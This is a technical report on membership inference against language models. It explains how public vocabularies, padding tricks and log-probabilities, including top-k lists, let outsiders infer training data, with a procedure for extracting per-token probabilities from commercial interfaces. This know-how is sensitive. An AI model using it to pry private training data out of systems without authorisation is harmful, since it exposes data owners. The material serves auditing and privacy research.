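# Using a language model's output probabilities to test whether tokens and strings were in its training data

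## Tokens, probabilities and what an outsider can see

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train the model by running it over a very large collection of text and adjusting it, step by step, to give more probability to the pieces that actually come next. They rarely publish this collection, but the model's probabilities keep some trace of it. An outsider who can see those probabilities can sometimes work out whether the collection included a given word, name or passage.

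A language model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens, or units of text, that it can read and write. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens, most of them ordinary words and parts of words. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, as entry 43,453. The token is a Reddit user's handle. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced several such handles to r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards one post at a time and keep a chart of the most prolific.

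This token's entry in GPT-2's vocabulary shows only that the name was common in the text used to build the vocabulary. It doesn't show that the token was in GPT-2's training text, because a developer can train the model on different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested models that share this vocabulary and found the token under-trained (rarely or never present in the training text) in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2 itself.

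### How a vocabulary comes about

The usual recipe is byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted for translation systems. Those systems had word lists of 30,000 to 50,000 entries and no good way to handle a word outside the list. One of the paper's toy texts contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Leaving out a marker for the ends of words, the algorithm runs like this:

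1. Split every word into characters. The toy text has ten different ones, and they are the starting vocabulary.
2. Count each pair of neighbours. "e" and "s" stand side by side nine times (six in "newest", three in "widest"), and so do "s" and "t". No pair is more common.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol, taking the first in case of a tie. "es" becomes entry eleven.
4. Count again and merge again. "es" and "t" give "est" (nine times), "l" and "o" give "lo" (seven), "lo" and "w" give "low" (seven).
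5. Stop after a number of merges fixed in advance, here four, which makes a vocabulary of fourteen. To split new text, apply the same merges in the same order. "lowest", which is not in the toy text, comes out as "low" and "est".

Merging never deletes a vocabulary entry, so "es" still has one at the end. But every "es" in the toy text is part of an "est", so if a model trained on this text, "es" would never appear as a token. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing in their data, where every "safeguar" had merged into "safeguard". GPT-2's vocabulary has both " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan", another of the counting handles.

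The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Below, *tokenizer corpus* means the text used to build its vocabulary, and *model corpus* means the text used to train the model. According to Land and Bartolo, the tokenizer is typically built separately, on a smaller dataset that ideally resembles the model corpus. The two corpora often differ. GPT-J and Phi-2 reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on other text, while GPT-NeoX's vocabulary was built from The Pile, the same dataset the model trained on. Land and Bartolo tested roughly a thousand of the most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 200 as under-trained in GPT-J, compared with 10 in GPT-NeoX.

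### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model had only four tokens and produced these made-up logits after the words "The cat sat on the":

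| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " mat" | 3 | 20.09 | 66.5% | −0.41 |
| " sofa" | 2 | 7.39 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
| " roof" | 1 | 2.72 | 9.0% | −2.41 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | −4 | 0.02 | 0.06% | −7.41 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability. It equals the logit minus a constant (3.41 here), so the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. No probability is exactly zero, so even a token absent from the model corpus gets a small share. These values apply only to this preceding text. The username is unlikely after "The cat sat on the" whether or not it was in the data, because hardly any name would fit there. A useful test needs a context in which a well-trained token would get a high probability.

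Training leaves a mark on these numbers because each step adjusts the logits. Suppose the training text continues with " mat". The step pushes the logit of " mat" up in proportion to 1 minus its probability (0.335), and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. A token that occurs in the model corpus is pushed up each time it comes next, while one that never occurs is only pushed down. Each downward push is tiny, but there is one at every position in the corpus, and Land and Bartolo describe the resulting model as reliably giving such tokens very negative logits.

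A model's probability for a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the string's probability is 1%. These products soon become too small to handle, so testers add the log-probabilities instead (−4.61 here) and usually divide by the number of tokens (−1.54) to compare strings of different lengths.

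### What the tester holds

How much of this a tester can see depends on the kind of access. With **white-box** access, the tester has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can compute any logit for any text. With **gray-box** access, the tester sees how text splits into tokens and the tokens' probabilities, but not the weights. With **black-box** access, the tester sees only the text the model generates.

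*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) and *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) call a tester gray-box if they can see the model's output probabilities and black-box if they can see only its text. Many other papers use the terms differently. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for a tester who can read the logits and "label-only" for one who gets only text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) combines the two terms as "label-only black-box". *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) bases the distinction on knowledge of the data, so its gray-box tester can query the model and also has part of its training set.

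| What the tester holds | Term used here | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | white-box | also white-box in He and colleagues; Wu and Cao add the full training set |
| Tokenization and token probabilities | gray-box | black-box in He and colleagues |
| Generated text only | black-box | label-only in He and colleagues; label-only black-box in Zhu and Yang |

The mismatch matters when someone reads a claim that a method works "with black-box access". Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. Wu and Cao classify it as black-box in their survey and Niu and colleagues classify it as gray-box, but it needs token probabilities under either label. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies in a software library, tiktoken, so a tester may know exactly how a text splits into tokens and still get only text back from the model. This in-between case counts as black-box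 here because the model returns no probabilities.

### Membership inference as a game

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data, in which case the item is called a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines the task as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of data, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a member or an item from the same population that is outside the training set. The adversary receives the item, may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must say whether the item is a member.

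Almost every method computes a score for the item and declares it a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members correctly declared members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly declared members. If three members score 9, 7 and 4, and three non-members score 6, 3 and 2, a threshold of 5 gives a true positive rate of 67% (two of three) and a false positive rate of 33% (one of three). Raising the threshold to 6.5 lowers the false positive rate to 0% without changing the true positive rate.

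The AUC summarises a test's performance in a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. In the toy example, the member scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 89%. Random guessing would give 50%.

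Carlini and colleagues think the AUC is the wrong measure, and their case is strong for audits. They compare two imaginary tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first can establish anything about a particular person. In an experiment with an image classifier, a simple test based on the model's error was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Someone who claims that a company trained on their book needs that number far more than the AUC.

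Outside the laboratory, testers have to find their own control strings, which should be of the same kind as the string being tested and known, or almost certain, to be absent from the training data. They need these controls as a baseline for the string's score, because no one has randomly decided whether to include the string in training or supplied strings certified to be absent.

### One token or a whole string

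Two different questions hide in "was this in the training data?", and they call for different evidence.

The first question is whether a single vocabulary token appeared in the model's training corpus, and if so, whether it appeared more than a handful of times. Nearly all tokens occur often enough that a model can easily produce them when the context calls for it, so a token that it can hardly produce at all stands out. The test is therefore much better at showing that a token was nearly absent than that it was present. Land and Bartolo call tokens identified this way "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for cases with clear evidence that the token never occurred. This report uses the terms the same way.

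The second question is whether the tokens of a longer string, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a page of a novel, occurred in that order in the training data. The tokens are usually all common, so each passes the first test on its own. The evidence for the whole string is that the model gives it a higher probability than it would if the string were new to it. This signal is much fainter than the one in the first test. He and colleagues point out that developers now train on so much text, with each item passing through the model once or a few times, that the average error on training text is nearly the same as on new text. A predictable string can also get a high probability even if it was not in the training data.

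A username can appear in the training data even if the token with the same letters does not. GPT-2's vocabulary has no entry for "SolidGoldMagikarp" without the leading space, so the tokenizer breaks the name into smaller pieces where Reddit writes it as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp". A corpus could contain that spelling many times without ever containing the token. Finding that the token is under-trained therefore does not show that the string was absent from the training data.

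Zhu and Yang ask the still broader question of whether information about a person or an organisation was in the model's training data in any wording. Neither a token test nor a test of one string can answer this.

### In what sense this is a side channel

In computer security, a side channel is a leak from the way a system runs, rather than from a flaw in its design. The textbook example is a chip whose power use or timing reveals its secret key. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) apply the term to the components around a model, such as the tokenizer and the filters on its training data and output. They say a side channel exists when probing those components reveals significantly more about the data than probing the model alone. One example is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that blocks output matching its training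 code. They dated the collection of that code to October 2021 by checking which pieces of a public project the filter let through.

They treat the tokenizer the same way, and show that its vocabulary can be recovered even when the developer keeps it secret. A model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once. They state a fact ("My favorite color is red"), add a long run of padding made of one repeated string, and ask for the fact again. If the string is a single token, the padding is short enough for the fact to stay in range, and the model answers "red". If it is two tokens, the padding takes up twice the room and pushes the fact out. Repeating this with longer and longer strings recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", and took 819,869,857 queries.

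Under that definition, the vocabulary is a side channel but the probabilities are not, because producing probabilities is what the model itself does. From here on, this report uses the term more loosely to mean anything a developer exposes for another purpose that lets an outsider infer what the training data contained, including both vocabulary files and log-probabilities.

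## What the public vocabulary shows, and how to draw up candidates

Anyone can download a public vocabulary file and search it without querying the model. Most entries are uninformative, because any large collection of English text would produce tokens for " weather" and " Tuesday". The useful entries are odd ones, such as usernames, spam phrases and variable names from a particular program. An odd string gets its own token only if it was frequent in the tokenizer corpus, and a tester can sometimes work out which source made it frequent.

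### The cutoff

Because byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair next, the count of the last merged pair works as a cutoff. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, write this as a threshold rule:

$$t \in V \iff \operatorname{freq}_C(t) \ge \theta$$

A string $t$ is in the vocabulary $V$ exactly when its count in the tokenizer corpus $C$ reaches the cutoff $\theta$. Suppose the cutoff is 300, and a tester wants to know whether the corpus included the archive of a small gardening forum. With made-up counts:

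| String | Count in the rest of the corpus | Count in the forum | Token without the forum? | Token with the forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " weather" | 90,000 | 1,500 | yes | yes |
| " MossOtter" (a member's name) | 20 | 400 | no | yes |
| " slugproof" | 10 | 150 | no | no |

Only " MossOtter" is informative. If it has a token, the forum was very probably in the corpus, and if it has none, the forum was probably absent. " weather" has a token whether or not the forum was in the corpus. " slugproof" has none either way, so its lack of a token isn't evidence that the forum was absent.

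In practice, a tester doesn't know the counts in the rest of the corpus and has to work with probabilities. If " MossOtter" would have a 90% chance of becoming a token with the forum in the corpus and a 2% chance without it, finding the token multiplies the odds that the forum was in the corpus by 45. Jain and colleagues show that, under the threshold rule, the best possible test adds up the logarithms of such ratios, one for each string. The largest terms come from strings that are frequent in the dataset under test and rare elsewhere. The proof assumes that each token is independent evidence, which isn't quite true. " MossOtter" might bring a fragment such as " MossOtt" into the vocabulary with it, and the two together should count for little more than one.

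The rule simplifies the algorithm in other ways too. The algorithm counts pairs at each merge, after earlier merges have changed the symbols, and strings compete for a fixed number of places in the vocabulary. The rule also doesn't cover tokens that developers add by hand, which never had to reach any count.

A larger vocabulary has a lower frequency cutoff. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) trained one list of merges up to 1,048,576 entries and cut it short to get every smaller vocabulary. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens on the same corpus keeps all the old entries and adds 100,000 rarer ones, so a token in a large vocabulary may not be very frequent. Jain and colleagues started with a 200,000-token vocabulary trained on roughly 840,000 web pages and deleted every token that occurred fewer than 256 times, which removed about 115,000 tokens.

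### One document can be enough

The threshold rule counts a string's total occurrences, even if they all come from one document, so a single repetitive document can add tokens to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo could check this in StarCoder2, a family of code models, because the project published its tokenizer corpus. They traced several long tokens to one document that demonstrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text without spaces. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" came from one document full of base-64 strings, which encode binary data as letters and digits. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the Swiss German of eastern Switzerland, came from a single source file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

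An experiment by Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, also supports this. They made up a five-letter string, inserted it 40 times into a single document and trained a tokenizer with 200,000 entries. Their two best tests distinguished documents in the corpus from those outside it without error. This is the easiest possible case, since the string occurred nowhere else.

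The StarCoder2 cases show rights holders that a single page can leave a visible trace in the vocabulary, but also that a token made from an author's name may come from a page that repeats the name for unrelated reasons and contains none of the author's work. Land and Bartolo suggest that developers limit how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

### Gambling and adult spam in the GPT-4o vocabulary

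The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has about 200,000 entries, and its Chinese part has drawn attention since its release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, went through its more than 1,600 long Chinese tokens, meaning those of more than two characters. A panel of six academics and six students, all native speakers, sorted them by hand and searched Google when a meaning was unclear. They labelled 773 tokens, or 46.6%, as "polluted":

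| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd or out of context | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |

The label covers anything undesirable, uncommon or useless, so it includes harmless phrases such as "watch online" and "free video", but gambling and adult content alone make up 41%. The older vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has no such tokens. OpenAI kept the newer vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5, and many of these models cannot reliably repeat the spam tokens.

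For eight other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues used a language model they had trained on the panel's labels. Its counts are much lower, such as 118 in BLOOM, 48 in Qwen and 19 in GLM-4, and less reliable. The 19 in GLM-4 include "sexual disease", the large video site iQiyi, and the games Honor of Kings and League of Legends, all of which an ordinary Chinese news corpus would contain.

Spam reaches such counts by repetition. In mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and spam at the top and bottom. The name of one lottery game appeared on the page 67 times.

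### Estimating frequency from the token ID

Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how frequent a token was from its ID, its position in the vocabulary. Merging starts with the most frequent pairs, so low IDs tend to belong to common tokens and high IDs to rare ones. They trained tokenizers on open corpora, where they could count every token, and plotted count against ID on logarithmic scales. The points scatter around a falling line, so the count $F$ of token number $i$ is roughly

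$$F(i) = e^{a} \cdot i^{\,b}$$

with $b$ negative. They fitted a middle line with half the points on each side, and two outer lines that enclose almost all of them.

Their best-known figure concerns one token, number 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult film actress. The calculation has three steps:

1. Read the token's frequency off the middle line and weigh it by its length in bytes. The name comes to 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
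2. Collect pages with the name from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and measure how much of their text the name takes up. The published figures imply about 0.017%.
3. Divide the share from step 1 by the share from step 2. Pages of this kind come to about 0.5% of the Chinese training text.

As a check, they mixed pages of this kind into The Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in the GPT-4o vocabulary. Three fragments of the name that are also GPT-4o tokens landed close to their positions there too. Proportions clearly above or below 0.5% gave a worse match.

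The estimate is still rough. OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders can't check it directly. On mC4, where Zhang and colleagues could check the method, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese data was polluted, when the true share was 2.14%. Lines fitted on one corpus also don't always fit another. For three of four open corpora, at least 96% of the tested tokens fell between outer lines fitted elsewhere, but for the fourth, Dolma, only 60% to 69% did. The check with The Pile also measures something slightly different, because the calculation gives polluted text as a share of the Chinese text, while the experiment added 0.5% to a corpus that is mostly English.

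They also estimate that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello" (token 188,633). The two IDs are so close that the fitted line gives them nearly the same count. Because the formula weights tokens by bytes, the name's five characters against the greeting's two account for a factor of 2.5, so the two strings were probably about equally frequent. It is still remarkable for a name to be about as common as a greeting, and this comparison needs only the order of the IDs. The 0.5% figure is reliable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

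### Testing whether a whole dataset was in the tokenizer corpus

Looking for odd tokens by eye finds striking cases but gives no error rate. To measure error rates, Tong and colleagues built the first membership tests for tokenizers. Training a realistic language model costs far more than most academic budgets allow, but the team could train a tokenizer with 200,000 entries in about a minute and a half. To test membership of whole websites, they took 1,681,296 pages from 4,133 sites in C4, a public web corpus, trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, and tried to tell which half each site was in.

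Their best test, Vocabulary Overlap, works in four steps:

1. Train 96 "shadow" tokenizers on random samples of similar data, some with the site in question and some without it.
2. Remove every token that turns up in both groups, which leaves the distinctive ones.
3. Measure how many distinctive tokens the target vocabulary shares with each shadow vocabulary.
4. Declare the site a member if the overlap is clearly larger with the shadows that had the site.

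Another version, Frequency Estimation, takes less compute because it needs only one shadow tokenizer. It looks for at least one token in the target vocabulary that is rare overall and occurs mostly on the site. A further test compared the order of the merges, on the theory that training on a site would change that order.

Jain and colleagues, working on the same benchmark, look at the site's own text instead of comparing vocabularies. They split the text with the target tokenizer and measure what share of the resulting tokens are rare, meaning that few shadow vocabularies contain them. Then they subtract the share they would expect if the site had not been in the corpus, which they get from shadows trained without it. If 0.6% of the site's tokens are rare and the expected share is 0.1%, the signal is the difference of 0.5 percentage points. The final score combines this difference with two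 broader measures of rarity and uses 8 to 20 shadows.

| Test | AUC at 80,000 tokens | AUC at 200,000 tokens | True positive rate at 80,000 | True positive rate at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order | 49.3% | 49.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Frequency Estimation | 61.0% | 74.0% | 21.3% | 27.9% |
| Vocabulary Overlap | 69.3% | 77.1% | 26.8% | 34.6% |
| Rare-token share | 75.0% | 87.5% | 23.5% | 36.8% |

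The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 1%. Every test except merge order improves with vocabulary size, as expected from the threshold rule, because a larger vocabulary has a lower cutoff and so includes more of the strings particular to a site. Larger sites are also easier to detect. With a vocabulary of 200,000, Vocabulary Overlap reaches an AUC of 88.2% for sites of 800 to 1,200 pages, compared with 74.7% for sites of fewer than 400 pages.

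The rare-token test has the best AUC at every vocabulary size, but at the strict threshold it does worse than Vocabulary Overlap for vocabularies of 140,000 tokens or fewer. Jain and colleagues explain that small vocabularies contain few nearly unique tokens, which the most confident verdicts depend on. Even in the best case, the test misses 63% of the sites that were in the corpus when it wrongly flags 1% of those that were not.

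Tong and colleagues also report finding nearly 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The benchmark has only about 2,070 non-member sites, so that rate means no false alarms at all, and a test with a true false positive rate of 0.1% could easily produce none by chance.

Tong and colleagues' tokenizers compress text about as well as commercial ones, but nobody has run these tests on a commercial tokenizer with known training data. The threshold rule suggests that the results would be worse for a much larger corpus and the same vocabulary size, because the cutoff rises with the corpus and a name mentioned a few hundred times on one site might no longer reach it. The tests don't need shadow data from exactly the same source. When Tong and colleagues trained the target tokenizer on The Pile and the shadow tokenizers on C4, Vocabulary Overlap had an AUC of 75.7%, although its true positive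 rate fell to 21%.

### Defences that don't remove the signal

The signal comes from rare tokens, so one defence is to delete them. Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this lowered the AUC of Vocabulary Overlap from 77.1% to 71.7%, so most of the leak remained. The deletion worsened the tokenizer's compression by about 1% at most.

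Jain and colleagues then tested the same defence against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the test. The adjusted tests still had an AUC of about 76%, which fell to about 59% only with a minimum count of 256, the setting that deleted more than half of the vocabulary. The defence did weaken the tests at the strict threshold, where the rare-token test found 13% to 16% of members and Vocabulary Overlap found 22% to 31%. With a minimum count of 32 and 80,000 tokens, the rare-token test scored 82.3%, higher than its 75.0% with no defence, probably because Jain and colleagues retuned the score for the defended tokenizers but kept a fixed formula for the undefended ones. The undefended tokenizers may therefore leak more than the table suggests.

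Another defence is to pick each merge at random, with a probability that grows with the pair's count, instead of always merging the most frequent pair. Tong and colleagues found that this protected the data only when it made compression much worse. Jain and colleagues got an AUC of about 71% regardless of the amount of randomness. They argue that once the tester knows which tokens exist, merge order adds almost no information about a single dataset, and the near-50% scores in the table support this.

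Merge order does matter for other questions. Many tokenizers come with a list of every merge in order, and according to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), this list gives an attacker more information than the vocabulary alone. Jonathan Hayase and colleagues had earlier used it to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in a tokenizer corpus. Dropping the list would make such estimates harder but leave the rare tokens in the vocabulary.

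Jain and colleagues also tried two more targeted defences. Deleting only the tokens that revealed members cut a naive attacker's AUC to 54.8%, but text from the affected sites then split into unusually many small tokens, and an attacker who checked for this raised the AUC back to 69.4%. They also limited how much each site could contribute, which is close to Land and Bartolo's suggestion. This worked with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (AUC 52.3%) but failed with 200,000 (72.5%). They did not test adding formal privacy noise to the counts during tokenizer training, so a working defence may still exist.

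### Drawing up the candidate list

Most testers have a single question, such as whether a model saw a certain username, and need a clean list of tokens to test. A raw vocabulary is full of entries that would give misleading results. Much of this procedure follows Land and Bartolo's checks:

1. **Find out where the vocabulary came from.** Alibaba built the Qwen vocabulary by extending the one OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta did the same for Llama 3. An odd token in the inherited part is evidence about OpenAI's tokenizer corpus, not about Alibaba's or Meta's.
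2. **Decode each token into text, and set aside those that fail.** UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters, and a token may hold only part of a character. Keep a separate note of tokens for the 13 byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses. The model almost certainly never saw them, so they are a good reference for what an untrained token looks like.
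3. **Encode the text again, and set aside tokens that don't come back.** If the tokenizer turns a token's text into different tokens, ordinary text can never produce that token. Land and Bartolo call these unreachable. In Cohere's Command R models they found more than 1,400, all emojis that someone had added by hand. Use the tokenizer version that the developer recommends, because Gemma and Yi had bugs that made reachable tokens look unreachable.
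4. **Put special tokens on their own list.** These are control markers, usually in angle or square brackets, for things such as the start of a text. Developers insert them on purpose, so the threshold rule doesn't apply. Some that should be untrained turn out to have been in the training data, probably because programming guides mention them.
5. **Mark fragments of longer tokens.** For every token, look for longer tokens that contain it. "TrileptonPatTuple", in the vocabulary Anthropic published for Claude 2, is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Like "es" in the earlier toy text, such a fragment may never come up as a token. Don't delete every token that is part of another, since " the" is part of " there" and perfectly common by itself. Where a merge list exists, it shows which two pieces made up each token.
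6. **Keep variants with different first characters apart.** A leading space makes a different token, as with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabulary also has tokens that begin with other characters, such as "$PostalCodesNL". Putting a space in front of such a token can change how the tokenizer splits it. Record each token exactly, including invisible characters such as tabs, and test it only in a context where the tokenizer would really produce it.

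The unreachable tokens in step 3, which today's tokenizer can't produce, may still have been in the training data, because the tokenizer may have changed since training. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks. Its training data is public, and many of these tokens occur there. They became unreachable partly because an update to a software library changed how the tokenizer splits text.

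If the developer keeps the vocabulary secret, a tester can recover parts of it with the padding trick of Debenedetti and colleagues. Recovering the whole vocabulary takes a very large number of queries, but finding out how the model splits a particular text into tokens took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

### What the list leaves open

A token's place in the vocabulary is evidence only about the corpus used to train the tokenizer, and developers rarely document in full how closely the model's training corpus matches it. Tong and colleagues list LLaMA, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models whose tokenizers were trained on the same data as the model, and ChatGLM as one that borrowed OpenAI's tokenizer. Even when the data is shared, the tokenizer may have been trained on only a sample. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer was built from 24 gigabytes of text. A developer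 can also filter spam or remove duplicates from the model's training data after finishing the vocabulary.

StarCoder2 can hardly produce the long "Lorem ipsum" tokens, even though they are in its vocabulary. This led Land and Bartolo to look for the tokens' source, and they found the exact document that put them there.

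## Obtaining the probabilities: open weights, top-k lists and interfaces that return none

After listing the candidates, the tester needs the model's probability for each one. If the developer has published the weights, the tester can compute every probability exactly. Some commercial interfaces instead return a top-k list, which gives the k most probable next tokens at each step and their log-probabilities. Others return only text, so the tester has to estimate probabilities from many sampled replies. At the end of 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3 series and all Claude models return only text.

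### With the weights

A model that reads a text computes logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, so a single pass is enough:

1. Split the string into tokens. If the model trained with a start-of-text marker, put it in front, so that the first real token has something to follow.
2. Run the model once. The output is a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token.
3. Apply the softmax function to each row.
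4. In each row, read off the probability of the token that comes next in the string. For "The cat sat on the mat", the row for the second "the" gives the probability of " mat".

A text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000 give 200 million numbers, so scripts usually keep only one per row. Single-token tests can also use the rest of the row, which holds the probability of every other vocabulary token after the same text. One pass can therefore cover thousands of candidates.

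Testers who rent access to an open-weight model may get much less than this. Text Generation Inference (TGI) is Hugging Face's program for running such models on a server. According to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, it returns log-probabilities for generated tokens on request, but returns them for the text the user sends only if the operator launched the server with a particular option. It doesn't normally return full logits. A tester should ask the host about that option, or rent a bare machine and load the weights there.

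### With a top-k list

Suppose an interface returns 20 tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.98, the smallest being 0.0005, and the candidate isn't among them. It can't be more probable than the last token on the list, or it would have taken that token's place. It also can't exceed 0.02, because all the unlisted tokens share what is left. The smaller limit is the one that counts, so the candidate's probability is at most 0.0005:

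$$p_{\text{missing}} \le \min\Big(p_{\text{smallest}},\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\Big)$$

A token missing from a top-k list can't have a higher probability than the smallest one listed, or than the probability left over after adding up the list. The leftover is the tighter limit when the list is short and the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens. If the five listed tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.009, the leftover is 0.001, well below the smallest listed value.

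The list gives no useful lower limit on the probability of an unlisted candidate. In the 20-token example, with a vocabulary of 200,000, the average unlisted token has a probability of one in ten million, a log-probability of about −16. The candidate's log-probability could be anywhere from −7.6 to below −16.

An upper limit on the probability is often enough to test a single token. If a well-trained token would get 90%, the tester only needs to know that this one gets at most 0.05%. For a string, the tester is looking for a high probability, which an upper limit can't show. It can only provide evidence that the string wasn't in the training data.

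### Scoring a string takes about one query per token

Google Cloud's reference for Gemini describes the returned values as the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generated, with the top candidates at each step. A string that the tester sends as input gets no such values, so the tester has to ask about one token at a time:

1. Send the first token of the string and request one more token with its top-k list.
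2. Look up the string's real second token in the list, and note its log-probability or, if it is missing, the upper limit.
3. Send the first two tokens of the string, whatever the model generated, and look up the third.
4. Continue to the end of the string.

Every query needs the true preceding text, because the probabilities depend on it. If the string continues with " mat" but the model generates " sofa", all later lists in that reply give probabilities for text that follows " sofa". While the model's output matches the string, one reply covers several tokens, and the tester only needs a new query after a mismatch. This saves most of the queries for a passage that the model can recite.

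For a passage of 300 tokens, the plain method takes about 300 queries and 45,000 input tokens, since each query repeats the text so far. At GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (OpenAI's *Changelog*, 2026), this costs about 9 cents. Adding 50 control strings of the same length raises the total to about $5 and 15,000 queries. The provider's rate limits are likely to be a bigger problem than the price.

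A string's score is often only an upper limit, because a single token missing from its top-k list is enough to make it one. For example, if two tokens in a three-token string have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the third is missing from its list and has a probability of at most 0.0005, the log-probabilities add up to at most −9.9. If the missing token's real probability is one in ten million, the total is −18.4.

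A tester can sometimes still compare a candidate string with control strings. If the candidate scores exactly −8 and a control scores at most −9.9, the candidate's score is certainly higher. If both strings have missing tokens, the tester may be unable to tell which scores higher. Min-K% Prob is affected most, because it relies on the unlikely tokens that top-k lists leave out.

In 2024, researchers combined partial results from many queries to recover more of a model's output distribution than providers had meant to show. Providers then restricted their interfaces.

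### Which commercial interfaces return log-probabilities

Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a stretch of working before they answer, can return log-probabilities, but only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". This is the default for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* warns that requests for log-probabilities at any other setting will fail. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. Many developers believe that reasoning models never return log-probabilities. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that this had been so since o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model.

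| Model | Log-probabilities | Announced shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | with reasoning off | none |
| GPT-5.2 | with reasoning off | none |
| GPT-5.1 | with reasoning off | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | no | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | 14 January 2027 |

The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's list of models. The entry for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is inferred from the guide, which tells developers to remove the log-probability settings only when reasoning is on.

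Support for top-k lists is inconsistent. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned lists of five tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the generated token, but gave a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got a list of 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. When the interface returns only the generated token's log-probability, that value still limits the probability of every other token. If the generated token has probability 0.7, any other has at most 0.3.

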